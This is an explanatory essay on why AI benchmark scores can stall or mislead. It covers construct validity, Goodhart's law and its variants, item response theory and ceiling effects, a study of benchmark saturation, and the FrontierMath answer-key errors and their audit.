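# When a benchmark score stops improving: Goodhart's law and tests that measure the wrong thing

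## Benchmarks, the properties they stand for, and Goodhart's law

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. Each task, called an item, might be a school mathematics problem or a bug report from a real software project that the model has to resolve. The grader, which determines whether an answer counts as correct, may be an answer key, a program's automatic tests, a person or another model. Most benchmarks report the percentage of items for which the grader accepts the model's answer. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and researchers plot them over time to see how fast the field is progressing.

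Few of these people care whether a model can repair a particular list of bugs that programmers fixed years ago. They want to know how well it can program, and the score may be a fair proxy for that for long stretches. But suppose the best score on a coding benchmark rises only six points in six months, as it did on the widely used SWE-bench Verified, while programmers report that new models finish jobs the old ones could not begin. The programmers may be too easily impressed and the models may have nearly stopped improving, or the test may no longer measure improvement. The chart looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

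### What a score is evidence for

Psychologists have terms for this difficulty. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is one example. Coding skill and mathematical reasoning are also constructs, attributed to models instead of people. Nobody can observe them directly, but a benchmark gives indirect evidence of them. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test's score as a measure of its construct.

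If a company wants to know how often a model fixes a certain kind of bug in certain projects, and the test items are a fair sample of those bugs, it can use the score as a direct estimate without construct validation. Cronbach and Meehl called for construct validation when no external criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being measured. This applies to a benchmark once someone interprets its score as "coding ability".

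Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a researcher tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show how well X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs much more evidence. X should also agree with what acquaintances say about a person's tenseness, and patients with anxiety disorders should score high on it. It should be nearly unrelated to vocational aims, since otherwise it might be measuring academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and put rough bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (the differences between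 scores that would recur on a retest) has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity would suggest that at least 36% does reflect creativity. The true share for a test labeled "creativity" could then be anywhere from 36% to 84%.

Cronbach and Meehl also described the problem facing the evaluator with the flat coding score. When two supposed measures of one construct disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether the first measure, the second, or the idea of the construct is at fault. Users' impressions are not automatically more trustworthy than the score. Early intelligence tests earned trust because they agreed with teachers' judgements, but by 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would sooner look for what had distorted the teachers' view than reject the test.

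Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test itself, because scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting as well as on the items. He grouped the ways a test can go wrong into two categories. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test covers too little of what it is meant to measure. For example, a coding benchmark made up of small bug fixes leaves out the design of new systems, so a model could get much better at design without scoring any higher.

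Messick called the other threat construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that the score also depends on things outside the construct, which can lower or raise it. Poor readers score too low on a test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading, and pupils who already know the passage in a reading test score too high. Similarly, a benchmark score is too low when the grader rejects a working program because a function lacks a name the task never mentioned. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or solutions in a model's training data, can make the score too high. One benchmark can have both problems, and the errors may partly cancel, so a believable total is weak evidence that the test is sound.

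Messick admitted that what counts as irrelevant is open to dispute. Skill in explaining mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Similarly, a model's ability to use a command line is irrelevant to a test of algorithms but relevant to a test of software engineering. Evaluators who have not agreed on which construct they want to measure can argue indefinitely over whether a benchmark is broken.

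### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Messick's threats can be present when a test first appears, whereas Goodhart's law describes what happens later, once people start to act on the numbers. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, Goodhart calls the remark a humorous "throwaway line" based on limited observation.

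The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 could have upset any economic relationship, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the monetary aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, cites a comparison of several developed economies in which each country's targeted aggregate behaved differently from its other aggregates. General turmoil would have affected targeted and untargeted aggregates alike, so this difference suggests that the targeting itself caused some of the breakdown.

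The best-known version of Goodhart's law is shorter and broader than the original. In *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar, who had taken it from Goodhart. The paper's next example gets less attention but bears more directly on benchmarks. The more an upper-second-class degree becomes the expected result, the worse it separates one student from another. This can happen without students cheating or learning less, because too many of them reach the same mark.

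Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law independently. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first and Goodhart second. Campbell's law, best known from a 1976 article, is that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. For benchmarks, this distortion would mean that laboratories put their effort into whatever raises scores on popular tests and neglect the rest of their work.

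### Four mechanisms

The phrase "ceases to be a good measure" does not explain how the link between a measure and its goal breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and keeps the options whose M is above some threshold. For example, a laboratory might care about coding skill (G), see only benchmark scores (M), and use those scores to choose which of several versions of a model (the options) to release. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the effect, which often occur together.

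*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If a version's score M equals its skill G plus random error, choosing the highest M also favors lucky errors. Suppose skill and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 4 across the versions. The best estimate of how far a version's skill is above average is its score's lead over the average multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)), here 4/8. A version that scores six points above average is therefore probably only about three points above average in skill. Choosing it is still sensible, and the remedy is to discount its lead. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, rates this the easiest variant to beat.

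*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A benchmark of short programming puzzles could fail in the same way. Its scores may track the ability to handle large projects quite well among weak models, but stop doing so among strong models that solve nearly every puzzle. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart, since the change can be sharp and data from the ordinary range show little sign of it.

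In the *causal* variant, someone acts on the score in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a laboratory notices that capable models do well on multiple-choice questions, so it trains its own model to eliminate implausible options. This raises the score without adding to the model's knowledge. Psychologists had a test for such cases decades earlier. Cronbach and Meehl report the rule that a test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both test results and schoolwork, but little validity if coaching improves only the test results.

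*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Suppose customers buy the top-ranked model because they want a good assistant. A vendor that wants the top rank and knows how they choose can tune a model to the quirks of one leaderboard, which makes the ranking a poor guide to quality for those customers.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post on an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the regressional variant does not resemble anything in the original law, and that a definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection is partly right, because Goodhart was describing a relationship that broke down under pressure, whereas a noisy score is noisy before anyone selects on it. But when people select the highest score, that noise predictably leads them to overestimate the winner.

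### Inflated scores and hidden progress

Most writing on Goodhart's law is about inflated scores, where the number improves but the thing it stands for does not. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe English hospitals under heavy pressure to treat emergency patients quickly. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported being seen in that time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. For example, if a rare grader bug can give a model full marks, the highest scores will tend to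 come from the bug.

When a benchmark stalls, the opposite happens, and the property rises while the score hardly moves. The closest formal result is the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). In this case, skill and error are normally distributed, skill varies more than error, and only models that score above a high threshold m are considered. As m rises, the average skill of those models grows in proportion to m, while the correlation between their skill and score shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Their scores bunch together just above the threshold, but the error in each score stays as large as before, so luck decides more and more of the ranking. This explains leaderboards whose top places mean little. It does not explain a flat score, because the score in this setup has no upper limit and keeps rising with skill, whereas a percentage cannot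 exceed 100.

An inflated score can also hide later progress, making a large advance look like a stall. For example, an older model might solve 60% of a benchmark's items by its own ability and get another 15% right because it has memorised the solutions, for a score of 75%. If its successor has memorised nothing and solves 78%, the score rises by only three points, although ability has risen by eighteen.

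It helps to distinguish two senses of "Goodhart's law". In the strict sense, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's, selection or optimisation weakens a link that used to hold between a proxy and the property it stands for. In the loose sense, people invoke the law for any bad proxy, including one that was poor or too limited in range from the start. Thomas and Uminsky describe a proxy that was poor from the start. Researchers looked in medical records for predictors of stroke and found, among others, accidental injuries and benign breast lumps. The records showed who had been to a doctor and received a diagnosis, rather than who had suffered a stroke. Nobody had gamed this proxy, and it would have been just as poor if nobody had ever used it as a target.

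The AI benchmark HotpotQA shows both faults. It asks a system to answer a question from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and to pick out the sentences that support the answer, which serve as its explanation. The leaderboard compares these sentences with the ones human annotators chose. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) took ten systems from the leaderboard and had people rate their explanations. The automatic scores correlated poorly with the ratings and became less informative as the field used them more. This decline with use points to Goodhart's law in the strict sense, whereas poor correlation alone could mean that the measure never worked well. Ten systems are a small sample, however, and the researchers call their evidence initial.

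A stall in benchmark scores is a Goodhart effect in the strict sense only if the fault behind it would not exist had nobody trained on the benchmark or chosen models by it. Wrong answer keys, graders that reject correct programs, and items too easy to separate strong models would exist anyway. Memorised solutions may qualify as a Goodhart effect, and so may a benchmark that developers have worked on for so long that little remains except its defective items. Stalls at the top of the scale are harder to classify. If laboratories pushed their models there by aiming at that benchmark, Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant of Goodhart's law applies. If the models got there through general improvement, they have merely outgrown the test. The difference affects what an evaluator should do. Fresh items kept secret from developers are a reasonable answer to memorisation, but scores on them will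 stall in the same way if the new answer keys contain as many errors as the old ones.

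## Why a score flattens near its limits while ability still grows

A score can level off while models keep improving, even if every answer key is right, the grader makes no mistakes and no developer has seen the items. A percentage cannot rise above 100 or fall below 0, and it becomes insensitive to changes in ability well before it reaches either limit. How soon this happens depends on how hard the items are for the models taking the test.

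### Item response theory

Item response theory, a standard tool of educational and psychological testing, predicts the chance that a test taker answers an item correctly. Its two-parameter version uses one number for the test taker and two for the item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%, and discrimination sets how steeply P rises around that point. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which fits such curves to language models, gives the example of an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. A model's chance of solving it rises from 50% when its ability matches the item's difficulty to 92% one unit higher and 99% two units higher. The item separates models of similar ability very well, but only over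 a narrow range of ability.

The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, drops discrimination and keeps only the difference between ability and difficulty. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes this model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the two-parameter version to score language models by estimated ability instead of accuracy, because accuracy gives every item the same weight.

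Suppose a test has 500 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. The expected score is then P. The table shows how much each further unit of ability adds to the score and compares that gain with its standard error. This is the typical size of the random error in the difference between two models' scores. For a single score, the standard error is the square root of P(1 − P)/500.

| Ability rises from | Expected score | Gain (points) | Standard error of the gain (points) | Gain divided by its error |
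|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50.0% to 73.1% | 23.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 1 to 2 | 73.1% to 88.1% | 15.0 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 88.1% to 95.3% | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 to 4 | 95.3% to 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% to 99.3% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 95% level. The step from 4 to 5 falls short, although the model improves by as much as it did from 0 to 1. The expected number of failures drops from 24 to 9 to 3 as ability rises from 3 to 4 to 5, and one or two lucky answers can hide the difference between 9 and 3. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the step from 0 to 1, an evaluator needs about 66 items of this kind, compared with about 1,500 for the step from 4 to 5.

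The random error in the score also shrinks near 100%, but it only partly offsets the flattening of the curve. The error is proportional to the square root of P(1 − P), while the slope of the curve is proportional to P(1 − P) and so falls faster.

Converting scores into estimates of ability does not solve the problem for such a test. On these 500 items, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.09 units for a model at 0 and about 0.55 for a model at 5. Testing companies also calibrate items on large samples of people, while only tens or hundreds of AI models may be available. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates of difficulty and discrimination can be much less precise with so few models. An item that every model solves gives almost no information about how easy it is.

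The test's loss of sensitivity near its limits does not depend on the scale used for ability. The two models at 4 and 5 are 1.1 points apart on this test, but they would be 23 points apart on a test whose items all have difficulty 4. It is fair to object that the unit of ability is only a convention. Someone could stretch the scale so that equal steps always added equal points on this test, and going from 98% to 99% would then be a small improvement. That is a good reason not to read θ as a physical quantity.

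Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which widens the useful range but reduces sensitivity in part of it. If half of the 500 items had difficulty 0 and half had difficulty 4, each unit of ability from 0 to 5 would add between 11 and 13 points. The step from 0 to 1 would add only about half as many points as before, but the step from 4 to 5 would still raise the score.

### Upper limits below 100%, and floors

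The two-parameter curve assumes that a sufficiently able model always succeeds. A common extension replaces the 1 in the numerator with an upper limit d:

P = d / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The limit falls below 1 if even an excellent test taker sometimes fails, perhaps through a slip or a crashed run. With d = 0.9 in the example above, raising ability from 4 to 5 raises the score from 88.4% to 89.4%. Anyone who assumed a maximum of 100% would think the score could still rise by more than ten points, when it can rise by less than one. Faulty items can put a similar false ceiling on a whole benchmark.

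The curve is symmetrical, so a test that is too hard is as insensitive to improvement as one that is too easy. If every item has difficulty 5, a model whose ability rises from 0 to 1 improves its score only from 0.7% to 1.8%, or from about three solved items in 500 to nine. Evaluators call this loss of sensitivity a floor effect when it occurs near the bottom of the scale and a ceiling effect when it occurs near the top.

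Guessing makes floors worse, so a weak model can improve a good deal before its score clearly shows it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. If its ability rises from four units below the items' difficulty to three units below, its score on a free-response test would rise by 2.9 points, about 2.6 times the error. With guessing, the score rises by only 2.2 points, and the error is larger because the score is nearer 50%, so the gain is about 0.8 times the error.

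Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, produced both a ceiling and a floor on the same tasks by changing the pass mark. They used ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests in which each run earns a contest score, so they could re-mark existing runs as passes or failures at any pass mark. They sorted the top ten models into tiers, groups whose members the test cannot statistically separate. With the median human contestant as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten formed a single tier. This low pass mark hid differences between the models. The original contest scores split the same ten into three tiers, although Dong and colleagues regard only two as secure with so few tasks.

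A test can raise its bar for passing to separate models that are tied at the top. When Dong and colleagues required a run to match the contest winner, the ten best models released after 2025 separated into two tiers. But 89% of the models from before 2026 scored zero on every task, so the test could barely tell them apart. The researchers had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models, but when they kept only the 32 with verifiable dates, the later top ten were still tied under the low bar. The experiment raised the bar on fixed tasks, whereas a benchmark's successor usually has new tasks too. Still, it is good evidence that a pass/fail test with a single level of difficulty can separate models only within one band of ability.

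### Saturation and stagnation

The top models on a leaderboard can have nearly equal scores even when the test still has room for higher ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest systematic study of the subject cited here, distinguishes two states. A benchmark has stagnated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. It is saturated when those models are also approaching the highest score the test appears to allow.

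The distinction matters because stagnation can end. The models may share a weakness that a new method will remove, or the test may be too noisy to separate them. In conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough in how developers build models. A floor effect also counts as stagnation, since the scores are close together and far from the maximum.

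SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with the six-point rise in six months, looked stagnant by this definition in September 2026. Dong and colleagues found that its top ten agents (models together with the software that runs them) each solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks. Their scores spanned 3.6 points and one tier, down from 19.2 points and three tiers in September 2024. The statistical test could detect a difference of about 6.3 points four times out of five, so it was unlikely to rank agents this close together.

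Together, however, the ten agents solved 91% of the tasks. Some of these successes were presumably lucky, and the combined score counts the lucky successes of all ten agents, so it doesn't predict what any single agent could score. But for each agent, more than half of the tasks it failed were solved by at least one of the others, which would be surprising if 80% were a hard limit.

The simple curve also does not predict a stall at that level. With equally difficult items and an upper limit of 100%, a test on which models score 80% keeps 64% of its maximum sensitivity. But the score can stall there if the items fall into two groups of very different difficulty. Suppose 400 items have difficulty 0 and 100 have difficulty 8. A model whose ability improves from 4 to 5 goes from 78.9% to 80.4%, because it was already solving nearly all of the easy items and still solves almost none of the hard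 ones. On a test of equally difficult items, the same improvement from the same starting score would have added about 12 points. An overall score near 80% can therefore combine a ceiling on easy items with a floor on hard ones, which only results for individual items would show.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied how common saturation is and which benchmarks resist it. They drew candidate benchmarks mainly from 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear marking procedure and adequate leaderboard data, and added some to fill gaps in the sample. Twenty-three researchers then recorded properties of the final 60, such as age, number of items, answer format and known faults.

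To measure saturation, the team compared the best score on each leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divided the gap by its estimated standard error to get a ratio R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

The saturation index, exp(−R²), is 1 when the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. The researchers set n_eff, the "effective" number of items, to the square root of the actual number so that size would not dominate the results, since their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand.

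By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were very high (at least 0.9). In a regression that included many properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less. Benchmarks with secret items were no less saturated than public ones, nor were benchmarks with open-ended answers less saturated than those with a fixed set of options. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though age still differed enough between the groups to make the comparison uncertain.

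### How much the study can support

The count of 29 depends heavily on the choice of n_eff. Suppose the top five scores on a 500-item test run from 81% down to 78%. By default, the formula treats it as a test of about 22 items and gives an index of 0.94, or very high saturation. If all 500 items count, the index is 0.25, in the study's "low" band. The next table repeats the comparison for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as illustrations. The last column applies their formula with every item counted.

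| Benchmark | Items | Effective items (default) | Spread of top five (points) | Index (default) | Index (all items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 32 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 32 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 29 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 50 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

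Akhtar and colleagues report that only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same saturation band when every item counts. The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore fair evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak evidence that the "nearly half" figure holds for the field.

Counting every item is not obviously right either. It gives a "low" saturation rating to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, although few people would call saturation low when the top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%. The bands are part of the problem. A gap meets the usual 95% standard only when R is at least 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. Benchmarks with an index between 0.02 and 0.3 therefore fall in the "low" band even though their first and fifth models cannot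 be told apart using the index's own error estimate. Square-root scaling makes some allowance for sources of error that the simple formula leaves out, such as differences in how each laboratory ran the test, but the study does not show that this is the right allowance.

A second weakness is that the index measures stagnation rather than saturation. The definition of saturation requires scores near a ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the leading model is always at it. Of the first two benchmarks in the table, LiveBench has the higher index, although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers describe this case as stagnation. The formula also gives the same result for scores near a floor as for scores near a ceiling. If the top five models on a 500-item test scored between 0.8% and 1.8%, its index would be 0.92, the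 same as that of MATH-500.

The finding about test size follows partly from how the index is calculated, since more items reduce the estimated error and so lower the index. With scores of 81% and 78%, going from 500 items to 50,000 lowers the index from 0.94 to 0.54 without any change in the models. Larger tests do separate models better, but a survey of 60 benchmarks isn't needed to show this.

Age is a less certain predictor of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but the simple trend was not statistically significant. The regression that singles out age estimates about twenty coefficients from only 60 benchmarks, so its close fit to the data (an R² of 0.88, a different quantity from the ratio R above) is not strong support. Even if the trend is real, its cause is unknown. Akhtar and colleagues suggest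 that developers gradually optimise for a fixed test, which would be a Goodhart effect, but they acknowledge that their data do not identify the mechanism. Item response theory offers a simpler explanation. People wrote the older tests for weaker models, so today's models are further above the difficulty of the items, and this would be true even if nobody had trained on those tests.

The result on private test sets is the one most likely to mislead. Akhtar and Reuel list it as a myth that keeping a test set private protects a benchmark from saturation. But the current version of the paper includes only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, and an earlier copy included eight private ones. If two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Private benchmarks could saturate far less or far more often than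 public ones, and this sample would probably not show it. The comparison of answer formats is more reliable, since the two groups have 28 and 31 benchmarks and do not differ significantly in age.

Secrecy remains useful against memorised answers in any case, but it cannot stop an honest score from approaching 100%.

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, scores that converge near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the skill. A company that needs software to extract dates from invoices does not need a test that the best models still fail. It can keep the saturated test to check that new versions have not become worse, and choose among models by other means.

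How close to 100% a score needs to be depends on the use. Failure rates of 1.8% and 0.7% look almost the same on a leaderboard, but over a million invoices they mean about 18,000 and 7,000 mistakes. Even a perfect result on 500 items is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, which may be far too high for a medical or financial system.

Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most concerning on benchmarks with known validity problems, because people may conclude that models have acquired an ability the test never properly measured.

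## How wrong answer keys create a false ceiling

Item response theory assumes the answer key is correct, but people write the keys, and some are wrong. A model that correctly answers an item with a wrong key gets no credit. If a benchmark has enough of these items, scores will stop rising even as models become more capable, while the chart still seems to show room for improvement.

### The ceiling formula

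Suppose a test has open-ended answers, such as numbers, and a share e of its items has wrong keys. A solver that answers every item correctly scores 1 − e. If 5% of the keys are wrong, the ceiling is 95%.

A model can score above that ceiling only by matching some of the wrong keys. A model that scores S must have matched wrong keys on at least S − (1 − e) of all items. A score of 97% on this test means the model matched wrong keys on at least 2% of the items, or 40% of the faulty ones. The model may have memorised the keys or made the same mistake as the author. It may also have noticed a misprint and answered the question the author meant to ask, which is arguably a skill.

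The formula is different for multiple-choice tests because a solver can match a bad key by luck. If g is the chance that a perfect solver's choice agrees with the key on a faulty item, the ceiling is 1 − e(1 − g). The value of g depends on what is wrong with the item. The table assumes four options per item and the same fault in 8% of items.

| Fault | What a perfect solver does | g | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
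| The key marks a wrong option, though the right one is there | Picks the right option | 0 | 92% |
| No option is right | Guesses among the four | 1/4 | 94% |
| Two options are right, but the key accepts only one | Picks one of the two | 1/2 | 96% |

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models most. In a test with k options per question, the key may mark a wrong option as correct on a fraction e of the questions. If a model has true accuracy p and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, its expected score is (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)/(k − 1). A model that guesses blindly among four options scores 25% whatever e is. When e is 8%, a perfect model loses 8 points, and each ten-point gain in true accuracy raises the score by only about nine points.

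If wrong keys are no more likely to affect easy items than hard ones, the expected score on an open-ended test is (1 − e)p, where e is the share of items with wrong keys and p is the model's true accuracy. Every expected gap between models shrinks by the same factor, so their expected order stays the same. The test ranks them about as precisely as it would without the faulty items.

Here, e counts only faults that change which answer earns the mark. An item that omits an assumption every competent reader makes anyway is defective but still solvable. The share of items in which reviewers find errors is therefore an upper limit on e, and e is sometimes much lower.

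### FrontierMath and repeated attempts

The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first complete version had 350 problems. Tiers 1–3 had 300, ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 had 50 at research level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point or none. Twelve problems are public, so the scores came from the other 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

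In October 2025 the best score on a single run of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tried to establish how many of the remaining problems models could solve with luck and how many were beyond them. It used pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. This measure works only when guessing is very unlikely to succeed, as on FrontierMath, where answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times.

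| Attempts (N) | Solved at least once | Pass@N | Gain from doubling N (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

Some earlier evidence had suggested that pass@N rises by a constant amount each time N doubles, which would eventually take it to 100%. Here each doubling added about one percentage point less than the one before, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never pass 50%. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

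That check can't distinguish an impossible problem from one the model solves very rarely. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of a complete solution is about 1 in 1,000, and the model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of one success, even though it is capable of solving the problem.

Epoch AI then pooled all its runs of models from several developers. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. They mostly solved the same ones, but ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 that no other model had. Allowing generously for further attempts, Epoch AI estimated that the whole pool could solve at most 70%.

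That left 30% of the problems. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 7% when it first released FrontierMath and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. To be cautious, it assumed an error rate of 10%, subtracted this from the 30%, and concluded that current models probably could not solve about 20% of the benchmark.

The subtraction relies on a guessed error rate and on a guess that all the faulty problems are among the unsolvable 30%, since any that models could solve would already be in the 70%. If the same 10% of errors were spread evenly over the benchmark, sound problems that models couldn't solve would make up 27% of it.

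### The audit of 2026

The first guess was far too low. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models on the benchmark. Epoch AI started an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 picked out suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The count had risen by the time the corrected version came out on 12 June.

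| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Even 42% may be slightly low. Models tend to flag an error when their own answer differs from the key, so the screening was less likely to catch a mistake that the author and both models made.

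Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose "across the board" while the rankings stayed similar. The formula for open-ended tests predicts roughly this, because errors that lower every model's score by the same proportion hide progress without changing the rankings much.

It is harder to determine how much of the rise came from the repair, because the best scores before and after it come from different models, as the next table shows. The figures for the original version come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5. The 100% in the last row is from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that draws on Epoch AI's data.

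| Model | Version of the test | Score reported by | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | Epoch AI | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Original | OpenAI | 52.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | Epoch AI | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | OpenAI | | 97.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Corrected | Epoch AI | | 100% |

The counts limit how much of the improvement the repair can explain. On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19 of 48 problems, or 39.6%. The repair removed seven problems and corrected at most twelve of the remaining 41. If GPT-5.5 Pro had failed every faulty problem before the repair and solved every corrected one afterwards, it would have reached 31 out of 41, or 76%. Claude Fable 5 solved 36, so at least five of those must come from something other than the repair. The most likely explanation is a better model, though luck and differences in how the two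 companies ran the test could account for some of them.

The same calculation for Tiers 1–3 is inconclusive. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 152 of 290 problems, and full credit on all 123 corrected ones would have taken it to 96%, well above Claude Fable 5's 87%, so the corrections could in principle explain the entire jump to Fable's score. Running one older model on both versions of the benchmark would show how much of the jump they explain. This is the comparison to ask for whenever a developer announces a record on a revised benchmark.

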